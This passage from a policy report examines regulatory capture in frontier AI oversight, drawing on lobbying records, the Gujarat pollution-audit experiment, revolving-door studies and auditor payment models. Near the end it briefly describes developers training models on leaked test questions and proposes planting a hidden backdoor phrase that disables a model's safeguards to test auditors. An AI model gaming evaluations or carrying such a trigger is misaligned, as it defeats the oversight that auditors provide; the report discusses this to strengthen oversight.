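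Frontier developers are hard to separate completely from the rest of the industry. Google builds frontier models, but it also lobbies for its other businesses. Bloomberg Government counted only AI-related work and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for it in 2025. Its report, *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, lists Microsoft, Meta and Google as the biggest spenders. But AI-related lobbying can concern a data centre's electricity supply as well as model testing.

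The filings list the topics and the institutions contacted, but not what the company asked for. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models and on frameworks for safety oversight. It may have been asking for stricter oversight, looser oversight or a different kind. It contacted Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department, which contains the testing centre. Anthropic's topics included export controls and the president's order to rename AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability, but the filings cannot support a claim that broad.

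Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times (as quoted by PYMNTS) that the companies are lobbying for government support as much as against regulation. Her interpretation fits the lobbying topics better than opposition to regulation alone, since they include export controls and data centres as well as safety rules.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry. One of the European interviewees in the study by Wei and colleagues cited this figure. The EU was negotiating the AI Act that year, so the figure describes access to the people writing the law. It does not cover the more junior officials who would later question developers, and it does not show whether the meetings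 changed anyone's mind.

### Money for elections

Companies and their investors also spend money to influence who is elected to legislatures. The largest sums go through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) reported in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the super PAC Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million. That is over ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

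The super PAC Leading the Future generally opposes AI regulation. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Brockman's donation did not come from OpenAI, although legislators might see little difference. Meta set up two super PACs in 2025, one of which pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to candidates for state office who favour AI.

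Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which would require AI companies to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. The committee launched a multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat him while the bill awaited the governor's signature. An affiliated group announced $10 million of advertising for a single federal law that would override state laws.

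Even if its target won, a campaign of this kind could deter some other legislators from sponsoring similar bills by showing them the political risk. One interviewee said in 2024 that many elected officials had already understood Andreessen Horowitz's promise to fund candidates as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Researchers will find this effect very hard to measure because bills that nobody proposes leave no record.

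Anthropic formed a more conventional political action committee in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund it voluntarily, that each can legally give up to $5,000 a year, and that it will give to both parties. If 1,000 employees each gave the maximum, it would raise $5 million a year, one-twentieth of what Leading the Future had raised by late 2025. Forming the committee does not show which rules Anthropic wants.

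### The drafting of Europe's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It turns the Act's broad legal duties into steps that the AI Office's inspectors can check. The Act lets the office invite developers to help draw up such codes, and gives civil society groups, academics and others a supporting role. Developers therefore had a formal part in writing the standard that inspectors would use to judge them.

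Birhane and colleagues allege that the code became weaker at each stage of drafting, until protections for human rights were optional. If so, the AI Office could still act on risks to those rights, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and a voluntary code cannot change the law. But an inspector would find it harder to fault a company for ignoring those risks, because they would have to argue from a general definition instead of pointing to a step the company missed.

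Successive drafts could show that the text moved in a direction companies would like, but to meet Carpenter and Moss's test, critics would also need evidence that developers sought the change and helped cause it. Governments had their own reasons to want lighter rules. Birhane and colleagues mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had called for deregulation, and that German authorities wanted to apply the AI Act in an "innovation-friendly" way. The code might have become weaker even if developers hadn't tried to influence it. Drafting with the industry also has a benefit, because officials who have never trained a frontier model could easily demand a test that doesn't work.

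The evidence of intent is somewhat better for the Act itself. A European think-tank researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the computing-power threshold above which a model counts as advanced. A higher threshold would have left the AI safety unit with fewer models to supervise. That might also have suited a unit of 36 people, so a change that industry wants is not automatically bad for oversight.

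### Asking the officials themselves

Officials know better than outsiders whether they feel pressure or lack skills. Tran and colleagues cite a survey by Topazian and others of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. This fits the theory that agencies depend on whoever can supply expertise, but the comments officials found useful may not be the ones that changed their decisions. The finding also provides no evidence about political pressure or plans to leave, and the survey did not cover AI inspectors.

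Surveying AI inspectors would be difficult even if their managers agreed. If 14 of the safety unit's 36 staff answered a questionnaire and half of those 14 planned to leave within a year, the true share for the whole unit could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent, even if the respondents were a random sample. They probably would not be, since unhappy staff may be especially keen or afraid to answer. The unit is also so small that a manager could identify its only chemist from a few answers.

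Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones, and there will be more of them each year. But some who leave AI inspectorates will work for developers, and they may be reluctant to say that their new employer once put pressure on them. A survey would need to record where respondents went to work after leaving, as well as what they remember.

### When developers ask for stronger inspectors

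ABC News reported that OpenAI asked for more money and support for the American testing centre. That request fits poorly with a simple theory of capture, because a company that wanted no scrutiny would have been better off leaving the centre with $10 million a year.

Wei's interviewees gave several reasons a company might want regulation. One thought some companies sincerely put public health and safety first. Another suggested that large companies support rules when a competitor is doing something unpopular. The former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

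Suppose, for example, that a law required safety tests costing €20 million a year. A developer that already spent €18 million on such tests would pay only €2 million more, while a competitor that did no testing would pay the full €20 million. The first developer would gain from the law if its competitor's extra costs raised its own profit by more than €2 million. The public might gain too, because the competitor would now have to test its models. The law would be bad if the tests were useless or if they drove out a competitor whose models were safe, but not merely because a developer supported it for selfish reasons.

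Only three of the 17 interviews discussed using regulation to hold back competitors. One interviewee said that developers were not yet seeking this kind of protection because they had not commercialised their products. That reason is no longer persuasive, since Bloomberg Government describes OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the most highly valued start-ups in history. Another interviewee argued that the cost of training a frontier model, which can reach a billion dollars, already keeps small companies out. This argument is more convincing for companies that want to build frontier models than for smaller developers, which a badly drafted law might also cover. Dickinson's worry about rules that protect the largest companies applies mainly to those smaller developers.

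The theory doesn't explain OpenAI's request well, because the testing centre works by voluntary agreement and at public expense, so a larger budget would not force a competitor to spend anything. OpenAI could benefit in other ways. Government specialists might find dangerous flaws that its staff had missed, and a favourable result could reassure customers. A well-funded federal examiner would also strengthen the argument that states need not make their own rules, though nothing public shows that this was OpenAI's reason.

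Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that some companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. A developer's request that Congress fund the centre is therefore weak evidence of what it wants from an inspector. A request that Congress let the centre demand access to models and publish the results without the company's consent would be stronger evidence, because those powers could harm the developer's interests.

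## Randomised experiments with inspectors and auditors

A randomised experiment can show whether an auditor would report differently if someone else chose and paid it, which lobbying records cannot. There are too few frontier AI developers for a large trial of this kind, and the best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### How plants bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with the board's own inspections, ordered plants with high pollution potential to also submit a yearly audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied plants that used private audit firms. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a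 report to the plant and the board.

The plant chose the auditor and paid it directly, though the scheme had safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

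Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit. Textile plants were the most common kind in the study, and a proper audit of one would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples they reported. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then went to court to have the scheme abolished because the board did not follow up on the audits, but failed.

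### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could not pick lenient auditors or dismiss strict ones. They paid the auditors from a central fund at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the work and left a modest profit. Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, rechecked a random 20 per cent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

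In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, measured by how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

The colleges had a 20 per cent chance of rechecking any one reading, so an auditor who falsified readings for more clients was more likely to have one rechecked. If an auditor falsified one reading at each of ten plants, and the colleges chose readings independently, they had about an 89 per cent chance of rechecking at least one. An AI auditor who falsified one result for its only client would face a 20 per cent chance.

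### What the auditors and the plants did

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles from their boilers, and that 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. When the colleges measured plants under the same rules, 59 per cent of the readings were over the limit and only 19 per cent fell in that band. The colleges also found more very clean readings than the auditors had reported, apparently because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number slightly below the limit than to take a measurement.

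A cluster of readings just under a limit can have causes other than fraud. Plants might aim to comply as narrowly as they can, or industry might have persuaded the government to set the limit where most plants already were, which would be a form of regulatory capture. But in either case the colleges' readings would also have clustered just under the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, auditors under the new rules still placed 39 per cent of plants in the narrow band, while the colleges found 14 per cent there.

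Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. Its staff, training and professional ethics were the same at both kinds of plant, and only the terms of the work differed. The improvement therefore did not come from honest firms joining the scheme, or from extra income making a firm more honest in general.

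Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules. Readings varied so enormously that this is a large reduction. For one common measure of water pollution, it would be about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit was 30.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction also depends on a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11. However, they had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because the plants that produced them had long records of violations.

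The board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When its own inspectors found pollution between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in less than 10 per cent of cases. It did so in more than 70 per cent of cases when pollution was above ten times the limit. An honest audit report therefore gave a plant slightly over the limit little reason to clean up. AI developers would presumably react similarly, so an accurate audit might change little if neither a regulator nor customers acted on it.

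Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and incomplete estimates of abatement costs.

### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. With only 473 plants, separate groups for each part would have been too small to give useful estimates.

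The parts also depend on one another. If a central fund pays a good fee but the plant still picks the auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one. If a lottery picks the auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor still can't pay for the samples. Higher pay alone would give the auditor more money to pocket, because an auditor has a reason to protect a well-paid position only if somebody might catch a false report and remove them.

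The bonuses began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. At the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported at plants in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. This suggests that pay for accuracy helped on its own, but anything else that affected only those plants at the same time could also have caused the jump.

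Rechecks may also have helped on their own. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges rechecked some plants still under the old rules, without telling auditors beforehand that this could happen. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked then reported more accurately at other plants under the old rules, even though those plants still chose and paid them. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it matters for AI because a developer might accept a second examiner more readily than one assigned by lot. Relying on rechecks alone would be risky, since over several years a plant could still replace every auditor whose reports it disliked.

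Two years may also be too short to show how people learn to cheat under new rules. The colleges, for example, might eventually have started to collude with the auditors.

### More inspections, with little effect

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment, which the same researchers ran at the same time with the board's own inspectors. They doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

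Duflo and colleagues think the extra random visits did little because they went to the wrong plants. When the board's officials chose where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. Using a statistical model based on the experiment, the researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less secure than the finding that the extra visits did little.

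This finding weakens the case for preventing capture by taking decisions away from officials. Choosing inspections at random stops inspectors from sparing companies they are friendly with, but it also stops them from using what they know to decide where to inspect. In Gujarat, the benefit of that knowledge outweighed the harm from any favouritism on average, though some officials may still have spared plants they should have visited.

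The officials still had poor information, and the study concludes that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Together with the audit experiment, this suggests that the board lacked reliable readings more than it lacked visits. The AI Office may be in a similar position. If its safety unit doubled the number of models it tested but chose them at random, many of the extra tests would go to low-risk models. A few random tests would still be useful, because they would show the unit what it misses when it chooses the models itself.

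### Injuries in California and roads in Indonesia

Workplace safety inspections in California seem to have reduced harm even though officials chose the workplaces at random. The state's workplace safety agency carried out these inspections in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 uninspected ones. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and injury costs by 26 per cent. The effect lasted for at least five years, the longest period studied.

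The study is slightly less of an experiment than its title suggests. The agency chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list from which it drew, so they had to find comparison firms of similar size in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited, so firms they passed over could have ended up in the comparison group. The US Department of Labor therefore rates the causal evidence as "moderate". But its reviewers found that the inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends before the inspections, so the main result is probably right.

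The finding of "no detectable job loss" also does not prove that no jobs were lost. Employment and payroll hardly changed, and slightly fewer inspected firms closed than firms in the comparison group, but the plausible effect on sales ranged from a fall of about 8 per cent to a rise of about 9 per cent. Levine told Congress that the study could not rule out some harm to companies.

The researchers measured injuries using insurance claims instead of employers' own injury logs, a choice worth copying. Inspectors often find that American employers' logs are incomplete and order better records, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. AI inspectors will have the same difficulty with incident reports, because a developer that reports more incidents after an inspection may be running worse systems or may have started to count incidents properly.

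Johnson, Levine and Toffel later studied a federal programme that inspected the most dangerous workplaces, which had two to four times the average American injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In "Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting" (2023), they found that each inspection prevented 9 per cent of serious injuries there over five years, and that better targeting could have prevented more than twice as many. Random inspections can therefore reduce injuries. Gujarat's random visits may have done less because the extra ones went to plants where there was little to find.

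In "Monitoring Corruption" (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audits on more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a central government audit. Before construction began, officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that they were certain to be audited. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared the total with what the village claimed to have spent. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had little effect on average.

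The audits also led project officials to give more of the jobs to their relatives. Favouritism in hiring was harder for an auditor to condemn than missing gravel. A developer that expected an audit of its cyber tests might similarly take its shortcuts in an area the auditor did not examine.

Olken's auditors came from central government and had no obligations to the villages. His result supports frequent checks by an outsider, but it does not show whether an auditor working for the village head would have helped.

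### How far honest inspectors disagree

Rechecks in Gujarat worked because two competent teams measuring the same waste water should get roughly the same number. Many inspections require more judgement. "Does Peer Review Work?" (2017), by the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, describes a trial he ran with food inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding King County. He randomly assigned half the staff to peer review for about four months. Pairs of inspectors visited a restaurant or shop together, assessed it separately against the health code, and then discussed where they differed.

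The inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time when looking at identical conditions, even though they had the same training, worked from the same written code and had no money at stake. A difference between two inspectors is therefore poor evidence that one of them is dishonest. A regulator that paid these inspectors according to how well they agreed with a colleague would have penalised many of them for an honest opinion.

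The discussions improved the work. In more than 28,000 inspections that staff did alone, those in the peer review group found 17 to 19 per cent more violations than the control group, and their results seemed to become more consistent. Finding more violations is not always better, because inspectors can become too strict. The trial also gave managers a list of the rules that staff understood least.

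AISI and its American counterpart already publish some joint assessments. Without much extra work, each team could write down its verdict before comparing notes. They would then learn how often two competent groups disagree about the same model, and so how much weight one team's verdict deserves.

### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, relies on auditors that the companies hire. Members of the government's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised that by 31 December 2026 each would have an outside auditor and an internal team checking the safety of its models. They were also to announce by then how they would introduce controls that prevent models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected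 ways. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

The companies also said they would aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by 31 January to review compliance. This could help if the auditor reported to the committee, because independent directors have less to lose from a bad finding than the managers who built the model. But directors still answer to shareholders. The December milestones included no outside body to recheck the auditor's work, and the accord is voluntary. This mostly resembles the arrangement in Gujarat before the experiment, except that a Gujarat plant could legally have its electricity cut off.

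Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. This organisation could assign auditors and collect their fees centrally, which would make the accord much more like the Gujarat reform. It could also let six companies write the standard their own auditors use to judge them.

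California's legislators have considered other arrangements. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as proposed in spring 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. With several such bodies, a developer could have applied to the most lenient, so each body would have had a reason to become known for leniency. The attorney general's power to revoke a designation would have discouraged this. AB 1405, as drafted in the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. The register would have made bad auditors easier to trace, but developers would still have chosen and paid their auditors.

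In Europe, companies also pay the notified bodies that assess some of their high-risk systems. But the European Commission appoints the outside experts who test general-purpose models, so a developer cannot choose its own tester.

Embedded evaluators raise a slightly different problem, because they may become friendly with the people they examine. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Someone who works inside a developer can watch how staff use a model before release and may notice a risk that no formal test covers. But some psychologists and business scholars argue that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat results are evidence against the strongest version of this claim,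 because the same auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed. However, those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the results reveal little about what happens to someone who spends a year there. Rotating the evaluators would reduce the risk, but it would also replace people just as they came to understand the company.

The table compares the arrangements whose main terms are clear.

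| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The board, which rarely did so in practice | Duflo and colleagues |
| Gujarat, new rules | A lottery | A central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20 per cent of readings | Duflo and colleagues |
| White House Accord (December 2026) | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside the company, in the December milestones | CNA |
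| EU notified bodies | The Commission delegates the work | The company | The Commission, which can withdraw the work | European Commission |

### The case for private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors under public oversight, both for-profit and non-profit, should use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how its managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing everything would be dangerous, that companies cannot be trusted to assess themselves, and that governments should not have to supply all the expertise and speed the work requires.

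That last argument is persuasive because the public bodies are small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 developers each need a yearly audit that takes ten people two months. A government that did every audit itself would need 25 full-time examiners. If private auditors did the audits and the government repeated one in five, it would need only five. The AI Office could probably find five examiners more easily than 25. But private auditors would recruit from the same small group of specialists and could offer higher pay, so the plan might also make it harder for the government to keep its five.

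Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, with the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels do not exist yet. An audit that met the recommended baseline could therefore still miss deliberate deception by the company.

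One objection is that a developer that hires and pays its auditor recreates the old system in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues anticipate part of this. They call for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. They would have a public-interest body accredit auditors and remove bad ones.

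Gujarat already had some of these safeguards. The board certified auditors and could decertify them, and the law limited how long an auditor could serve one plant. Auditors still invented readings because hardly anybody checked. Accreditation will be much more useful if the accrediting body regularly repeats part of an auditor's work.

The model for that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Duflo and colleagues point out that three former chairmen of the US financial markets regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so a similar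 board for AI would add a check without removing the conflict of interest.

Companies can pay for audits without choosing the auditor. If the six signatories of the White House Accord each paid $10 million a year into a fund, a public body could assign the auditors and spend $60 million a year on audits. That is six times what Congress allowed the American testing centre in fiscal 2026. No company could withhold its contribution because it disliked a report. The companies might well refuse to join voluntarily, so the scheme would probably need a law.

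Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit from a larger market for audits. This potential benefit is a reason to have somebody else design the rules on pay, but it does not make the contributors wrong. They are among the few people who know what such an audit involves, and the different payment models they call for would make their own field less comfortable.

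A better argument than convenience for letting companies choose their auditors is that an auditor needs time to understand a complicated client, and a new one every year would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues accept this for financial audits and suggest assigning auditors for longer periods. They note that reputation may discipline auditors better in a market with a few large firms than in one with dozens of small ones, but add that American experience shows reputation is not enough without supervision. A public body could assign an auditor to an AI developer for, say, three years and forbid the developer to dismiss it in that time.

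### Repeating a judgement

The recheck is the part of the Gujarat reform that would be hardest to transfer to AI. A college could measure a plant's pollution again for a few hundred dollars and compare the result with a legal limit. Repeating a serious evaluation of a frontier model could take specialists several weeks, and the developer may have to provide the computing and access. There is also usually no legal limit to compare the result with, because the law does not state, for example, how much help with a cyber attack is too much.

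Parts of an AI audit are easy to repeat. A second team can run the same questions on the same version of a model, check whether a safeguard the company described exists, or reread the access logs for the model's weights. In one respect, repeating an inspection is even easier for AI than for pollution, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first auditor tested, whereas waste water has changed by the time a second inspector arrives. Auditors who have to save the model version, the questions and the results are also much easier to catch if they invent results.

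Two auditors may see identical results and disagree about whether the model is safe to release, as Ho's food inspectors disagreed about the same kitchen. If their pay depended on agreement, each would learn to guess the other's answer, and an auditor who noticed an unfamiliar danger would lose money for reporting it. Auditors should therefore be paid for accuracy only on the parts of an audit that have a checkable answer.

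Another way to test an auditor is to set a problem to which the examiner already knows the answer. In theoretical work, the economist David Rahman has proposed that an employer should sometimes secretly change what a monitor is supposed to observe and see whether the monitor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention the idea but did not need it, because pollution varied on its own. For AI, a public body could have a hidden fault put into a test copy of a model, such as a phrase that switches off its safeguards, and give the copy to an auditor as if it were genuine. An auditor who missed the fault would need better methods, and one who found it but did not report it would find it harder to explain why. The test would work only if the few people at the developer who knew about the fault did not warn the auditor.

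## Statistical studies of career moves, staff losses and funding

Researchers cannot randomly assign inspectors to future employers, so the evidence on careers comes from records that agencies, companies and officials already keep. Economists have used these records to compare officials who later joined industry with officials who stayed, and companies whose inspectors left with those whose inspectors stayed. Innocent explanations are hard to rule out. An inspector who goes easy on a company and then joins it may have wanted the job all along, or may simply have thought it was a good company.

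### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiner who decided each one and the law firm that filed it. Many examiners join these firms after a few years. In 2024 an examiner with two years' experience typically earned $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney could start on up to $160,000.

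Patent examiners granted patents 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often to firms that later hired them. Overall, the patent office granted 63 per cent of the applications. The lower figure comes from the strictest analysis, which compares an examiner's decisions on the future employer with the same examiner's decisions on other firms, and allows for some firms filing better applications than others.

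Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were weaker. This makes it less likely that an examiner happened to see strong applications from one firm, granted them, and then wanted to work there. Examiners also had little chance to pick out easy cases, because the office assigns applications within each specialist group more or less at random.

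Examiners who left also favoured firms that might have offered them a job but did not. In the strictest comparison, their grant rate was 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal area as their eventual employer. They were more generous to firms near their old university, while examiners who stayed at the office were not. The effect was strongest in years when private firms were hiring most. An examiner's opinion of a law firm would not normally change with the job market, so the hope of a job explains these patterns better than admiration does. Tabakovic and Wollmann think a tacit understanding is more likely than an explicit bargain.

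Examiners can easily do favours for law firms. The cover sheet on the office's letters names both the examiner and the firm, so each knows who the other is. Supervisors must review junior examiners' decisions, but they have their own cases and are under pressure to keep output high, so they mostly just sign.

### Lawyers and bank regulators

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, did almost the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 trial lawyers on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58 per cent were still at the SEC and 31 per cent had left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution,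 and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

Lawyers who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher while in government. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined one at the 75th percentile for this kind of work had handled cases with 28 per cent higher damages. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also each about 7 per cent more likely. However, among lawyers who joined specialist firms, those based in Washington and those whose new firms had many former SEC staff were more lenient on some measures.

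The biggest favour an SEC lawyer could do for industry would be to drop an investigation before charges were filed, but the SEC does not release records of dropped investigations. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), raised a similar objection in The New York Times. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before cases reached litigation. Comparing lawyers who left with those who stayed has another weakness, because those who stayed may have hoped for the same jobs. If that hope made both groups equally lenient, the comparison would not reveal it.

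Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More officials left for the private sector in states and years with strict enforcement, perhaps because companies wanted people who understood the regulators' demands. If officials had been lenient to win jobs, fewer should have left at those times. Lucca and colleagues admit that this test is somewhat naive, since favours to a single bank would not show up in the figures for a whole state.

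These results differ partly because the jobs reward different behaviour. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC is not itself the target of the case, and it can use court records to judge how hard an SEC lawyer fought. A firm that files patents loses directly from each rejection, and hardly anyone else notices a weak patent. The researchers also had different data, and only Tabakovic and Wollmann could match individual decisions to the firm that later hired the official.

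The effects of the revolving door may differ even within an agency. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, considered the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive and focused on the agency's leaders instead. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they argued that division heads who move between the SEC and industry may bring cultural biases with them, a concern that has little to do with how hard a trial lawyer pursues damages.

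AI testers look more like patent examiners than SEC lawyers, because the company they test may be the one they hope to join, and it often sees findings that nobody else outside government sees. A small inspectorate should therefore expect some leniency towards future employers unless it takes precautions. Unlike patent examiners, testers usually work in teams, and a colleague who has run the same tests can notice a softened conclusion more easily than a supervisor who has many files to sign.

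The AI bodies are too small for the same kind of study. If testers cleared 60 per cent of models from ordinary developers and 70 per cent from their own future employers, a researcher would need about 350 independent decisions of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, far more than the American centre's 40-odd evaluations by May 2026. Even clear evidence of favouritism would not show whether stopping staff from moving to industry would help, because none of these studies can be used to compare the leniency with the better recruits and extra effort that the prospect of an industry job may bring.

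### The KPMG leak

A regulator's employee can offer a future employer information as well as leniency. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG, whose audits had been doing badly in inspections, hired Brian Sweet from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors. Sweet brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Cynthia Holder, who also moved from the board to KPMG, later obtained newer lists of planned inspections from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and was looking for a job at KPMG. Senior KPMG staff used the lists to review and improve the audit files before the inspectors saw them.

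The scheme ended in early 2017 after someone inside KPMG reported it. The firm dismissed those involved, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle this case and a separate one about staff cheating on training exams.

The leak undermined the inspections because the board used a sample of audits to judge KPMG's work as a whole. Once KPMG had improved the sampled audits, good results were weak evidence about the rest. Similarly, a developer that knew an AI inspectorate's test questions could train its model to pass them. Switching off the developer's logs during a test would not stop a tester from remembering the questions and sharing them after changing jobs.

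A one-year cooling-off period would have made Sweet's list much less useful, since the board selects new audits every year. It would not have stopped Wada, who still worked there, but giving fewer employees access to the list might have. An AI inspectorate could similarly let each tester see only the questions they need, and replace the questions a tester has seen when that tester leaves for a developer. These precautions seem worth taking, even though we can't tell from a single scandal how often such leaks happen.

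### What cooling-off periods cost

Many cooling-off periods are fairly weak. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* describes the one-year rule that applied to Robert Khuzami, who had run the SEC's enforcement division. Like the general rule for senior American officials, it kept him from representing clients before his old agency but let him advise them behind the scenes. Such a rule does little to stop officials from hoping for a later job while they are still in office.

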